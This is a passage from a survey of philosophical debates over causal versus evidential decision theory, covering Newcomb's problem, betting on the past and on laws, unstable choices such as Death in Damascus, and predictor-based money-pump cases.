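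Ahmed finds a third conflict in quantum mechanics. A source sends a pair of particles to two distant receivers. You can set each receiver to 1, 2 or 3, and it then shows "yes" or "no". The readings always agree at matching settings and agree a quarter of the time at different settings. Suppose you must pick two different settings and bet on the readings. You win $1 if you correctly bet that they will differ, or $2 if you correctly bet that they will agree. Betting on a difference has an evidential value of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, and betting on agreement has one of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Now assume that neither receiver influences the other and that your settings don't influence the particles at the source. The perfect agreement at matching settings then implies that both particles leave the source with the same predetermined answer to each setting. With three settings and two possible answers, at least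 two settings must share an answer, so at least one of the three pairings of different settings would produce agreement. Averaged over the pairings, betting on agreement therefore has a causal value of at least 2/3, and betting on a difference has one of at most 2/3. The causal theory thus never prefers betting on a difference, even though that bet earns more on average. In *Causal decision theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton (2014) find such conflicts on three of eight hypotheses about the experiment, and argue that giving any of the three even a little credence is strong reason to reject causal decision theory. They concede that the many-worlds interpretation produces no conflict. A causalist could also give up the assumption that the receivers don't influence each other.

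### Joyce's reply

In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, Joyce denied that Betting on the Past is a real decision, though he had defended Newcomb's problem as one. According to Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), he thinks that if the past and the laws guarantee what you do, you could not have done otherwise and so could not have done better. On this view, the deterministic possibilities have no bearing on what you should do. If you are confident but not certain that a deterministic theory is true, you should weigh your options as if it were false, and raise your hand.

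Joyce accepts that people in a deterministic world make decisions. You can decide whether to carry an umbrella by considering rain and no rain, without mentioning anything that guarantees your choice. For Joyce, a problem stops being a decision only when the payoffs depend on facts that guarantee the choice. Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about those facts should make this difference. In one of their examples, you gain 200 or lose 100 from one option, depending on which deterministic story is true, and gain 100 from the other. You should take the gamble if you are nearly sure of the story in which you gain 200, but not if you are nearly sure of the one in which you lose 100. Joyce's reply doesn't allow for different advice in these two cases.

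Kment gives a more damaging case, in which you are nearly certain that determinism is true. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. A bet against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, you should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and bet against it, even though you would very probably lose $1,000,000 and could win only $1. Kment also doubts the premise that determinism rules out genuine decisions, because the past might guarantee what you do precisely by guaranteeing that you make a genuine decision to do it.

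### Repairs to the causal theory

Schwarz's post *Decision-making under determinism* traces the difficulty to the natural causalist idea that you should compare your options while holding fixed whatever you can't influence. You can't influence the past or the laws, but in a deterministic world they together leave only one thing you can do. McNamara writes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that if you had chosen differently, either the laws would have failed or the distant past would have been different.

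Cian Dorr prefers to let the past vary. On his view, if you had raised your hand, the laws would have held and the world would have been slightly different all the way back. A causal theory built on these counterfactuals gives Ahmed's answers to both bets. Ahmed objects that it no longer deserves the name "causal", and Schwarz partly agrees. Lowering your hand doesn't bring about the past you want, so it is unclear why it should count in favour of lowering it that you would then have had that past. Kment also shows that the problem returns if the bet is reworded to be on the proposition that the past *as it actually was*, together with whatever laws hold, guarantees that you lower your hand. Dorr's counterfactuals hold the laws fixed, so the truth of this proposition doesn't vary with your choice, and raising your hand again comes out better by 9. Dmitri Gallow has since proposed counterfactuals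 that preserve both the laws and the initial state of the universe, but Schwarz isn't convinced, for reasons he gives in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*.

Sandgren and Williamson keep the usual counterfactuals but ignore some of them. Their example is Simone, who is 99% confident of a proposition about the past. A bet on it would win her a car if it is true and cost her $10 if it is false, but she knows that if it is true, she is guaranteed to refuse the bet. Perhaps she *would* win the car if she bet, but she can't win it without breaking a law of nature, so hoping to win it is wishful thinking. Sandgren and Williamson tell her to cross out any outcome that she is certain would break the laws, adjust her credences to fit what remains, and then calculate causal value as usual. In Betting on the Past, this leaves a loss of $1 for raising and a gain of $1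 for lowering. In an ordinary Newcomb problem no outcome is crossed out, so their theory still recommends taking both boxes. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it does so in every version of the problem.

Crossing out outcomes doesn't help with Betting on the Laws, so Williamson and Sandgren offer separate solutions for it in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. One is to allow impossible situations in which you deny L, and so speak falsely, although the actual past and L both hold. Kment objects that two such similar cases should not need different solutions, and he gives a case that neither solution handles. Yesterday somebody tossed a biased coin that lands tails 60% of the time. Raising your hand wins $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, and lowering it wins $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. Each act could lawfully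 win or lose, so no outcomes are crossed out, and raising has the higher causal value by 0.4. But if you raise your hand, P is false, so you win only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 0.4. If you lower it, P is true, so you win if the coin landed tails, which has a probability of 0.6.

Kment's own theory assesses each option on the assumption that the option is compatible with everything your choice can't affect. If you are certain of determinism, the past and the laws permit you to raise your hand only if they guarantee that you will. Assuming that you *can* raise it then amounts to assuming that you *do*, and the option gets its evidential value. If you are certain that the past and the laws leave every option open, the assumption adds nothing and the option gets its causal value. In between, its value is a weighted average,

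U(A) = d × EV(A, if settled) + (1 − d) × CV(A, if not settled)

where d is your credence that facts beyond your influence settle whether you do A, given that they permit A.

This theory handles Kment's coin and Betting on the Past, but it sometimes recommends betting against a theory, L, that you think is true. Suppose you are 60% confident that L is true and guarantees that you will deny it, 10% confident that L is true and guarantees that you will affirm it, and 30% confident that L is false and the laws are chancy, with a one-in-seven chance that you will affirm L. Given that you can affirm L, the probability that L is true is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. Given that you can deny L, the probability that it is false is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. The theory therefore recommends denying L, although people who affirm it in this situation are right 70% of the time and people who deny it are right only 30% of the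 time. Kment finds this verdict plausible on reflection, but an evidentialist will think it makes the same mistake that Ahmed originally criticized.

Kment's theory also implies that anyone who is certain of determinism should take one box in Newcomb's problem, even if the predictor is only 99% reliable. Kment thinks causalists have independent grounds for restricting dominance reasoning, because it fails in Betting on the Past. The restricted principle supports taking both boxes only for people who think their choice is still open in the relevant sense.

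### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, asks whether some undiscovered version of the causal theory could do better, and proves that no theory in a very wide class can. On these theories, the value of an option is what you expect on the *supposition* that you choose it. Evidential and causal theories both belong to this class, but differ over how to make that supposition.

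Let D be a deterministic theory that you are confident is true. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900 was one that, together with D, guarantees that you now raise your hand. In the first problem, you affirm D by raising your hand and deny D by lowering it. In the second, you get a large prize if H is true, whatever you do, and a small bonus for lowering your hand. The second problem has the same structure as Newcomb's: H being true corresponds to the box being full, and lowering your hand corresponds to two-boxing. A causalist would like to raise her hand in the first problem and lower it in the second.

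To lower her hand in the second problem however large the prize is compared with the bonus, she must not regard H as any likelier on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she lowers it. This provides the middle step in a chain:

credence in D, supposing she raises her hand

≤ credence in H, supposing she raises her hand

≤ credence in H, supposing she lowers her hand

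≤ credence that D is false, supposing she lowers her hand

The first step holds because if D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true. The last step holds because if H is true and she lowers her hand, D must be false. But to prefer affirming D in the first problem, she needs the credence at the top of the chain to be higher than the one at the bottom, so no way of supposing an act yields both choices.

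An evidentialist can give up two-boxing. Elga, a causalist, has to give up either two-boxing here, betting on well-supported laws, or the suppositional framework, and he wishes he did not have to choose. The proof is probably Ahmed's best way to argue from these bets to one-boxing, since it needs only the intuition about laws, which even Schwarz shares. But it applies only to a Newcomb problem in which the past and the laws take the predictor's place. A causalist could one-box there and still two-box against an ordinary predictor, as Sandgren and Williamson hope to do.

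Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, objects that the proof uses the same credences in both problems. People's credences about their own acts shift as they deliberate, and the direction can depend on the prizes. Suppose you live in Hoboken and are 75% confident that a good predictor expected you to stay there tonight. She left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go there. Staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75, so you lean towards staying and grow surer that the money is in Hoboken. In a second case, she paid $20 into your bank account if she expected you to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus regardless. You should go, and as you set out you grow surer that she foresaw it. You start both cases with the same credences but act on different ones, and Fusco thinks a causalist can do the same in Elga's two problems.

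The reply seems to fall short, because the difficulty about laws arises whatever your credences are. Fusco accepts that supposing an act should not change your credence in something you know the act can't influence, and you can't influence H, which concerns the year 1900. However sure you have become that you will raise your hand, you would affirm a truth by raising it only if H is true. But if H is true and held fixed, you would also speak truly by lowering your hand, since D would then be false. So affirming D is never better than denying it. The New Jersey cases don't show this problem, because neither prize depends on the laws that predict your choice.

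### From an infallible predictor to a nearly infallible one

Some people who would otherwise take both boxes are tempted to take only one if the predictor can't be wrong, since the only possible results are then $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two. But if one-boxing is right against an infallible predictor, it is hard to believe that a tiny chance of error could make it wrong. Teddy Seidenfeld made this point in 1984, and Ahmed gave a more general argument in 2015. According to Sandgren and Williamson, Ahmed treats every Newcomb problem as a lottery between a predictor who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. If the predictor is 99% reliable, weighting the two cases by 99% and 1% gives the usual evidential values, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two.

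Sandgren and Williamson reply that a causalist may not divide up the possibilities this way, because whether the prediction is right depends on what you do. If the predictor expected one box, you make the prediction right by taking one and wrong by taking two. This answers the lottery argument, but Seidenfeld's worry remains, because Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether you need certainty, high confidence or knowledge that an outcome would break the laws before you exclude it.

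Kment accepts a sharp break, but on his theory it depends on whether you think that facts beyond your influence settle your choice, not on whether the predictor is infallible. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you think the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If you are certain that the past and the laws give one of your options a chance of 99.99% without guaranteeing it, one box is worth 500,000 to you and two boxes 501,000. These values stay the same for any higher chance short of a guarantee. When you become certain that the past and the laws guarantee your choice, the values change to 990,000 and 11,000.

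Kment defends the jump in value by tracing it to a jump in credence. He thinks you should assess one-boxing on the assumption that the past and the laws permit it. While they leave both options open, that assumption gives you no information about the box, and your credence in the million stays at 0.5. Once you are certain that they permit only one option, the assumption implies that you will one-box, so your credence jumps to 0.99 and the values jump with it. Anyone who finds it incredible that removing the last small chance that both options are open should make such a difference can take this as a reason to reject Kment's assumption. Lewis avoided any jump by taking both boxes even against an infallible predictor. A causalist who follows him will find it hard to explain why she should not also raise her hand in Betting on the Past and lose her dollar.

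## Unstable choices and sequences of choices

A causalist who raises her hand in Betting on the Past and loses a dollar can at least say that lowering it would have cost her $10. One-boxers have no such excuse, because someone who takes one box and finds the million knew before she chose that taking both would get her another $1,000. Ahmed thinks the best argument for two-boxing turns this complaint into a principle. As Weirich sets it out in his review, an option is irrational if you know that some alternative you can identify would leave you better off in your actual situation.

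### The advice of a friend who has looked

Causalists also make the complaint by imagining a friend who knows what is in the opaque box and would recommend taking both boxes whatever it held. In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz bases the argument on the general rule that if you would prefer one option to another once you learned the answer to some question, whatever that answer was, you should prefer it now. In Newcomb's problem, the question is what the opaque box contains.

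Ahmed thinks the rule has counterexamples. The night before a battle, a soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink. Armour would greatly improve his chances, and he cares far more about surviving than about drinking, so he should buy the armour. Now suppose a time-traveller tells him whether he will survive. If he is going to die, the armour is a waste of money, and if he is going to live, he doesn't need it. Ahmed concludes that the soldier should buy the drink whatever the time-traveller tells him, but the armour if he hears nothing.

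Schwarz doubts that the news would settle the soldier's preference. Suppose the soldier hears that he will die, and he decides on drink. He should then expect to die without armour, quite possibly from a blow that armour would have stopped, and it is hard to see how he could be happy with his decision. If he decides on armour instead, he should expect to die wearing it, and drink looks better. He has no steady preference for drink, so the rule doesn't apply. Schwarz suspects that people's intuitions about the soldier will divide as they do about Newcomb's problem. If so, the example gives two-boxers no reason to change their minds.

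### Newcomb-Insurance

Ahmed's more original reply is that causalists break their own principle. In a two-stage case called Newcomb-Insurance, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected you to one-box and nothing otherwise. You take one box or both. Before you open anything, you must bet on whether she predicted your choice correctly. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

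| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, then bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, then bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, then bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, both theories recommend betting that the prediction was right. A causalist who foresees that she will place this bet need only compare the first and third rows when she chooses her boxes. If she thinks the predictor probably expected her to take both boxes, two-boxing is better for her. She then takes both, bets that the prediction was right, and gets $25 for certain. She knew from the start that she could get $75 for certain by taking one box and betting that the prediction was wrong. So if the principle applies to sequences of choices, her sequence was irrational.

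An evidentialist does no better by this standard. She takes one box and bets that the predictor was right, so she either gains $125 or loses $75. Taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong would have left her $50 better off in each case, with a gain of $175 or a loss of $25. Ahmed can accept this because he denies that it matters what you would have got by acting otherwise. With a 90% reliable predictor, people who choose as the evidentialist does gain an average of $105, while people who take both boxes and bet against the predictor lose an average of $5.

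But a causalist who has used the principle against one-boxers has to explain why it covers one choice but not two. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells quote Ahmed's verdict that accepting the principle only for single choices "looks completely unmotivated".

Weirich argues that when you choose your boxes, you control that choice directly, but you control the sequence only indirectly, through choices you make one at a time. He therefore judges a sequence by judging each choice in it rather than by comparing whole sequences. The reply seems fair, but it weakens the original complaint. "You knew you could have had more" was supposed to be damning by itself, but on Weirich's view it is damning only if you could have had more by changing a single choice.

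Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, adds that being able to settle both choices at once can change what someone chooses. In his version the predictor always predicts your decision correctly, but you may also let a fair coin choose your boxes, and the predictor can't foresee how it will land. On the causal theory Schwarz favours, someone who makes the choices one at a time can take one box, bet that the predictor was right, and collect $125. Someone who could commit to both choices at once couldn't settle on that plan, because taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong would look $50 better. Her only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, which brings in $75 on average, so her extra control is bad news about what is in the box.

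In Psycho-Insurance, a case from Ahmed's last chapter, a causalist can take a sure loss. Pressing a button costs you $1 if the predictor expected you to press it and pays you $1 if she didn't. Afterwards you may bet that the predictor was right, to win $0.50 or lose $1.50. If you trust her enough to take the bet and you press the button, you lose $0.50 overall whatever she predicted. A causalist who thinks the predictor probably expected her to press will press, because otherwise she would probably lose $1.50 on the bet. She could have avoided any loss by neither pressing nor betting.

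Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, answers that the agent's opinion about the prediction should change as she deliberates. If she leans against pressing, she will grow confident that the predictor foresaw this. Her deliberation can settle on pressing, which she expects to cost her $0.50, on not pressing, which she expects to gain her $0.50, or on an even balance between the two, where she expects to break even. Schwarz thinks she should settle on not pressing, the best of the three.

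His theory first rules out decisions that fail a causalist version of Jeffrey's ratifiability test, then selects from the rest the one that would be the best news, as an evidentialist would. Only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, so one-boxing is ruled out before the evidentialist step.

### Two boxes without the principle

Spencer and Wells are two-boxers who think the could-have-done-better principle is false even for single choices. In one of their examples, four boxes stand in a row. The middle two are transparent and hold $9 each. One end box holds $10 and the other is empty. A reliable predictor put the $10 in the right end box if she expected you to choose from the left half of the row, and in the left end box if she expected you to choose from the right half.

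Suppose you expect to take the $9 on the left. You can then be confident that the $10 is at the right-hand end, so you know you could do better. But once you decide to take the right-hand box, you should expect that the predictor foresaw this and put the $10 at the other end. It is sensible to take the $9 and accept that you could have had $10.

Spencer and Wells therefore argue for two boxes in another way:

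1. If you can know which option would in fact bring you the most, and would still be able to know it after deciding on that option, you ought to choose it.
2. In Newcomb's problem you can know this about taking both boxes, and deciding to take both doesn't undermine the knowledge.
3. So you ought to take both boxes.

Ahmed suggested that the objectively best option is the one you would expect most from if you knew every fact about which your choice gives you no evidence. Your choice does give you evidence about what is in the opaque box, so those facts exclude its contents. One-boxing can therefore be objectively best even though two-boxing would get you $1,000 more.

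Spencer and Wells reply with a case involving three boxes. You know that the middle box holds $9, and that one of the outer boxes holds $10 and the other is empty. Suppose you think you are slightly intuitive, so that your choosing an outer box is weak evidence that it holds the $10. By Ahmed's measure, the $9 is then the objectively best choice, wherever the $10 actually is. This is hard to believe, since a little confidence in your intuition shouldn't affect which box it would be best to take. Schwarz notes that Ahmed elsewhere denies that any option is objectively right. That is probably the safer defence, but it means giving up the ordinary idea that a sensible choice can turn out to have been the wrong one.

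### Hiding from a predictor

The row of four boxes is an example of an *unstable* decision, in which settling on an option can give you evidence that another would be better. The best-known example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1978. Death's appointment book, written weeks ahead from reliable predictions, names the city where he will look for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. As you lean towards Aleppo, you grow confident that Death will be there, so Damascus looks safer, and as you lean towards Damascus the reverse happens. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains that under plausible assumptions you will eventually settle on thinking that Death is equally likely to be in either city. Neither city then looks better, so you have to break the tie somehow.

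Ahmed adds a coin to the story in a 2014 paper, which a post also called *Dicing with death* retells. For a small fee you can let a coin choose your city, and Death can't predict how it will land. The coin cuts your chance of dying from nearly 1 to 1/2, so it seems well worth the fee. But let a be your credence that Death is in Aleppo. If surviving is worth 1 and dying 0, the causal values are

Stay in Damascus: a

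Go to Aleppo: 1 − a

Toss the coin: 1/2 − the fee

Since a and 1 − a add up to 1, at least one is 1/2 or more. Causal decision theory therefore never recommends the coin, however small the fee.

Spencer describes a related case. You may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. One of the boxes holds $100 and the other is empty. A reliable predictor put the $100 in B if she expected you to take A, and in A if she expected you to take B. If she expected you to take the envelope, she tossed a coin to choose the box. The causal values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and the envelope is never the best option by that measure. Yet people who take the envelope always get $40, and people who take a box almost always get nothing.

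This case is harder for causalists than Newcomb's problem because the opportunity defence doesn't work. Everyone chooses between $40, $100 and nothing, so those who take a box can't say that the predictor left them less to choose from.

Spencer and Wells use a variation to argue against causal dominance itself. You press one of two buttons and receive the contents of the connected box. The predictor put $100 in the box whose button she expected you not to press, and nothing in the other. She is 90% reliable about people who press with their right hand, but no better than chance about people who press with their left. Using your right hand earns you an extra $5. Whichever box holds the money, pressing a button with your right hand is therefore $5 better than pressing the same button with your left. But people who use their right hand average $15, while people who use their left average $50.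 Spencer and Wells recommend using the left hand, even though that option is causally dominated.

A causalist might let evidence guide her choices in unstable cases. Ahmed argues that her preferences would then form a circle. He starts from a case of Andy Egan's, in which a button will kill all psychopaths. You would like a world without psychopaths and are confident that you aren't one, but only a psychopath would press the button. Intuitively, you shouldn't press it. Now imagine a second button that has the same effect for a small charge, although pressing it is no sign of being a psychopath. On causalist grounds, you should prefer the second button to doing nothing, and the first button to the second, because the first does the same thing for free. If you also prefer doing nothing to pressing the first button, your preferences form a circle. Ahmed concludes that the causalist has to press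 the first button. Weirich replies that your reasons for preferring one option to another can change with the options available, so preferences from three separate decisions needn't fit into a single ranking.

### Joyce's defence

In the 2018 volume *Newcomb's Problem*, Joyce instead defends the causal theory's advice. He argues that rational people deliberate until their beliefs and preferences settle, and that causal decision theory never misleads anyone who has done so. In the envelope case, you would end up thinking the $100 is equally likely to be in either box. Each box is then worth $50 to you, so it is permissible to take either box but not the envelope.

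It is hard to see how you could take either box, because as soon as you start to choose A, you get evidence that the money is in B. Joyce answers that at this point you *pick* a box rather than *choose* one. Picking is an arbitrary process that selects among equally good options and isn't affected by further changes in their value, so once you have started to pick, the thought that the other box now looks better doesn't stop you.

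Gallow tests this defence on a version of the coin case. You must drink from one of two vials, and a predictor who is 60% reliable has put poison in the one she expected you to drink. For a trivial sum you can let a coin decide, which lowers your chance of dying from 60% to 50%. Joyce thinks you shouldn't pay. He grants that you should pay in a slightly different problem, where you first decide whether to use the coin and, if you don't, choose a vial later. Your later choice would then be a dangerous consequence of your present decision. Joyce suggests that people who want to pay in the first problem are confusing it with the second.

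Gallow, who used to be a causal decision theorist and says he wanted to be convinced, can't see why the difference should matter. In both problems you reason for a while and then, unless you use the coin, leave the rest to an arbitrary process that the predictor can foresee and that gives you a 60% chance of drinking poison. Joyce can say that "leave it to picking" isn't among your options when the choice is between the left vial, the right vial and the coin. But then his theory permits you to leave it to picking, even though it would have told you to pay to avoid doing so if that had been an option. Gallow seems to have the stronger argument.

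### A seller who profits from causalists

Unstable decisions also give other people a way to make money from causalists. In Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each. You may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she expected you not to buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box you buy, the chance that it contains the $3 is only 25%, so your average result is

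0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

An evidentialist buys nothing. A causalist knows that at least one box contains money, because the seller can't have expected her to buy both. Her credences that the first box is full and that the second is full therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them must be 0.5 or more. By her reckoning, that box is worth at least

0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50

She buys it, and the seller makes an average profit of 25 cents.

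Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier stage. On Monday, the seller offers not to present the boxes on Tuesday for a fee of $0.20. The causalist foresees that she would otherwise buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays. She loses $0.20 for certain, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

Evidentialists also pay to control their later choices, for example by paying not to look inside the opaque box. Oesterheld and Conitzer think the causalist's payment is worse, because nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that could justify a change of view. She learns nothing about the boxes, and she has no more influence over their contents on Monday than on Tuesday.

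The seller needs to predict a causalist's choices only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can make a profit by replacing the $3 with any sum between $2 and about $2.22. Most people are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more rounds than it lost. Tossing a coin would help the buyer, but the seller could watch for this and empty the boxes if she saw it.

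In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies that they have attacked the wrong version of the theory. They value the boxes by the buyer's credences before she deliberates. On Schwarz's version, a decision to buy either box or neither would undermine itself, so she should stay undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an evidentialist. If the seller *can* foresee it, the buyer has no stable state. Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that she should then buy a box, but his theory doesn't explain why she shouldn't. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, he admits that he isn't sure what to say about such cases.

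In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow gives a case with a larger loss. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has left empty the box she expects you to end up with, put $100 in the one after it, and put a bill for $100 in the one before. Suppose you take A. If she expected you to keep it, A is empty and swapping gains you $40. If she expected you to swap, A holds the bill, and you lose $60 by swapping instead of $100 by keeping it. Swapping is $40 better either way, so a causalist always swaps and, against a perfect predictor, always loses $60. An evidentialist keeps the first box and breaks even.

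Gallow urges caution about what this proves. He compares a person at different times to a group of agents who can each act reasonably and still do badly together. Schwarz objects that this shouldn't happen when all the agents want the same thing, and here you want the largest total at both stages. Schwarz prefers to say that the set-up is rigged against causalists, because the predictor leaves bills for people who swap. This is the same opportunity defence as in Newcomb's problem, and anyone who rejected it there will reject it here.

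The seller and envelope cases count heavily against orthodox causal decision theory, but they don't show that anyone should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells think causal values should guide you only if you can know which option has the highest one and would still know it after deciding on that option. They therefore recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which meets this condition, but taking the envelope in the envelope case, which doesn't.

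Oesterheld and Conitzer describe another theory that gives similar results. The buyer keeps several sets of credences about the seller's boxes and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. The first box is probably empty on one set and the second is probably empty on another, so she buys neither. In Newcomb's problem two-boxing is $1,000 better on every set, so it is also $1,000 better in the worst case, and she takes both boxes. The drawback is that she sometimes turns down each of two bets although she knows that at least one would win. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but the orthodox causalist loses money to the seller by accepting one of two such bets.
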